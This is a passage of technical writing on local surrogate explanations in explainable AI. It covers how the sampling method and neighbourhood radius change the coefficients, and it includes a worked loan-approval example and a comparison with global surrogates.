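Samples close to the instance can still be impossible. About 73% of the noisy census records broke physical limits, even when the noise preserved correlations. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* explains why the share is so high. Most people have zero capital gains and zero capital losses, and symmetric noise makes each of these negative half the time. If the noise is independent, at least one is negative 75% of the time. Reducing the noise wouldn't help, because even tiny noise makes a zero negative half the time.

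Preserving correlations does reduce how often sampling produces combinations that are possible but rare. In tumour data, the average radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. Independent noise produced unusual pairs of these values 66% of the time, compared with 12% for noise that preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, both rates were about 7%.

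Burger points out that a surrogate can be accurate even if some of its samples are impossible or unusual. The harm these samples do depends largely on the model. A decision tree usually treats a negative capital gain like a gain of zero, because both fall below its lowest cut-off, so the impossible samples do little harm. A neural network may give quite different outputs for the two, in which case the surrogate would describe behaviour that no real person encounters.

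The choice of sampler can also change the coefficients without changing the fit. Burger's full results for shuffling features among the rows for similar people show this:

| How Burger changed the local rows | Different top feature | Mean squared error on similar people | Average error for the person herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 0.0064 | 0.043 |
| New random draw | 8% | 0.0064 | 0.044 |
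| Shuffled numerical features | 16% | 0.0064 | 0.034 |
| Shuffled categories | 18% | 0.0066 | 0.034 |
| Shuffled all features | 20% | 0.0066 | 0.034 |

Shuffling everything moved the coefficients about three times as far as a new draw did. It also reduced the error for the person herself, which suggests that more realistic samples don't always give better explanations.

When features are correlated, different surrogates can fit the same data almost equally well. If income and savings are nearly equal in every record, a surrogate that adds 2 × income gives nearly the same outputs as one that adds income and savings once each. Testing them on similar records can't show which one matches the model. To learn how the model's output changes when income rises and savings stay the same, the analyst has to query the model on records with that less common combination.

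### Varying the radius

Every radius has at least one of these drawbacks, so Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend trying a range of radii. In their half-moons experiment, accuracy improved as the ball shrank and then levelled off. One coefficient was positive in the largest ball and negative in smaller ones. Neither the accuracy nor the coefficients changed much between the two smallest of the four balls they pictured.

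They also fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, using a different draw of 200 points for each surrogate, to separate the effect of the radius from chance. As the radius grew, accuracy fell, the surrogates disagreed slightly more, and the same coefficient moved from negative to positive. The coefficient must have been zero at some radius in between, and an analyst who tried only that radius would have dismissed the feature.

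The loan model with a special rule for new customers behaves in a similar way. It approves customers with a tenure below 0.1 if their debt is below 0.3, and everyone else if their income is above 0.5. The table gives the coefficients for the applicant with an income of 0.4, a debt of 0.32 and a tenure of 0.05, when the bank samples uniformly within a set distance of her values and fits a line to the raw features:

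| Distance allowed on each feature | Income | Debt | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | −12.6 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Whole feature space | 1.35 | −0.13 | 0.11 |

The narrowest sample contains no approvals. The next one identifies debt, the only feature she could usefully change by a small amount. At 0.2, the sample includes many longer-standing customers, and income comes first. That ranking would mislead her if she applied again tomorrow, but it might help if she planned to wait until her tenure passed 0.1, since she would then need an income above 0.5. The sign of the tenure coefficient also changes, because longer tenure lowers the approval rate among people with similar incomes and debts but raises it across all applicants.

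Poyiadzi and colleagues argue from results like theirs against assuming a single right level of locality. They also consider wide coverage valuable in itself. Between two equally accurate and equally simple surrogates, they prefer the one that covers a wider region, because it generalises better.

Both arguments are sound, but some radii are still more suitable than others. Once the applicant says what she could realistically change, and by how much, most rows in the table are no longer relevant to her question. Wide coverage helps only if the surrogate stays accurate near her.

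Trying many radii requires fresh queries for each one, and it lets a bank that reports only one radius pick the explanation that suits it best. Reporting the results for every radius would prevent this and reveal any change of sign. If the coefficients barely change over a stretch of radii, as they do at the small end of Poyiadzi and colleagues' range, that is a good reason to trust them, unless they are stable only because the model's output never changes there.

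### When a global surrogate is the better answer

Sampling the whole feature space is appropriate for some purposes. A regulator who asks which features drive most of a bank's decisions needs a global surrogate, as does a developer choosing between two models. Combining hundreds of local explanations might answer the regulator's question, but the result would depend on which applicants the bank chose to include.

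A global surrogate can also be the better explanation for an individual if it is simple and tests show that it fits the model well on inputs close to hers. It then has the wider coverage that Poyiadzi and colleagues value, and she can check it against other people's decisions. If the model's output doesn't change anywhere near her input, a global surrogate at least gives her some information about what matters further away.

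The bank can also save a lot of computation by reusing one set of model outputs for every applicant, whereas local sampling needs new queries for each one. At the speed Ribeiro and colleagues reported for a random forest, 5,000 queries take about 3 seconds, so local explanations for 10,000 applicants would take more than eight hours.

None of this justifies presenting the global surrogate as an explanation of one decision. If the bank labels it as a description of the whole model, it can also serve as a baseline for the local explanations. For most longer-standing customers near the income cut-off, the local explanations would agree with it about income, but for new customers near the debt cut-off they would not. By examining that disagreement, the bank would find the rule that the global surrogate doesn't show.
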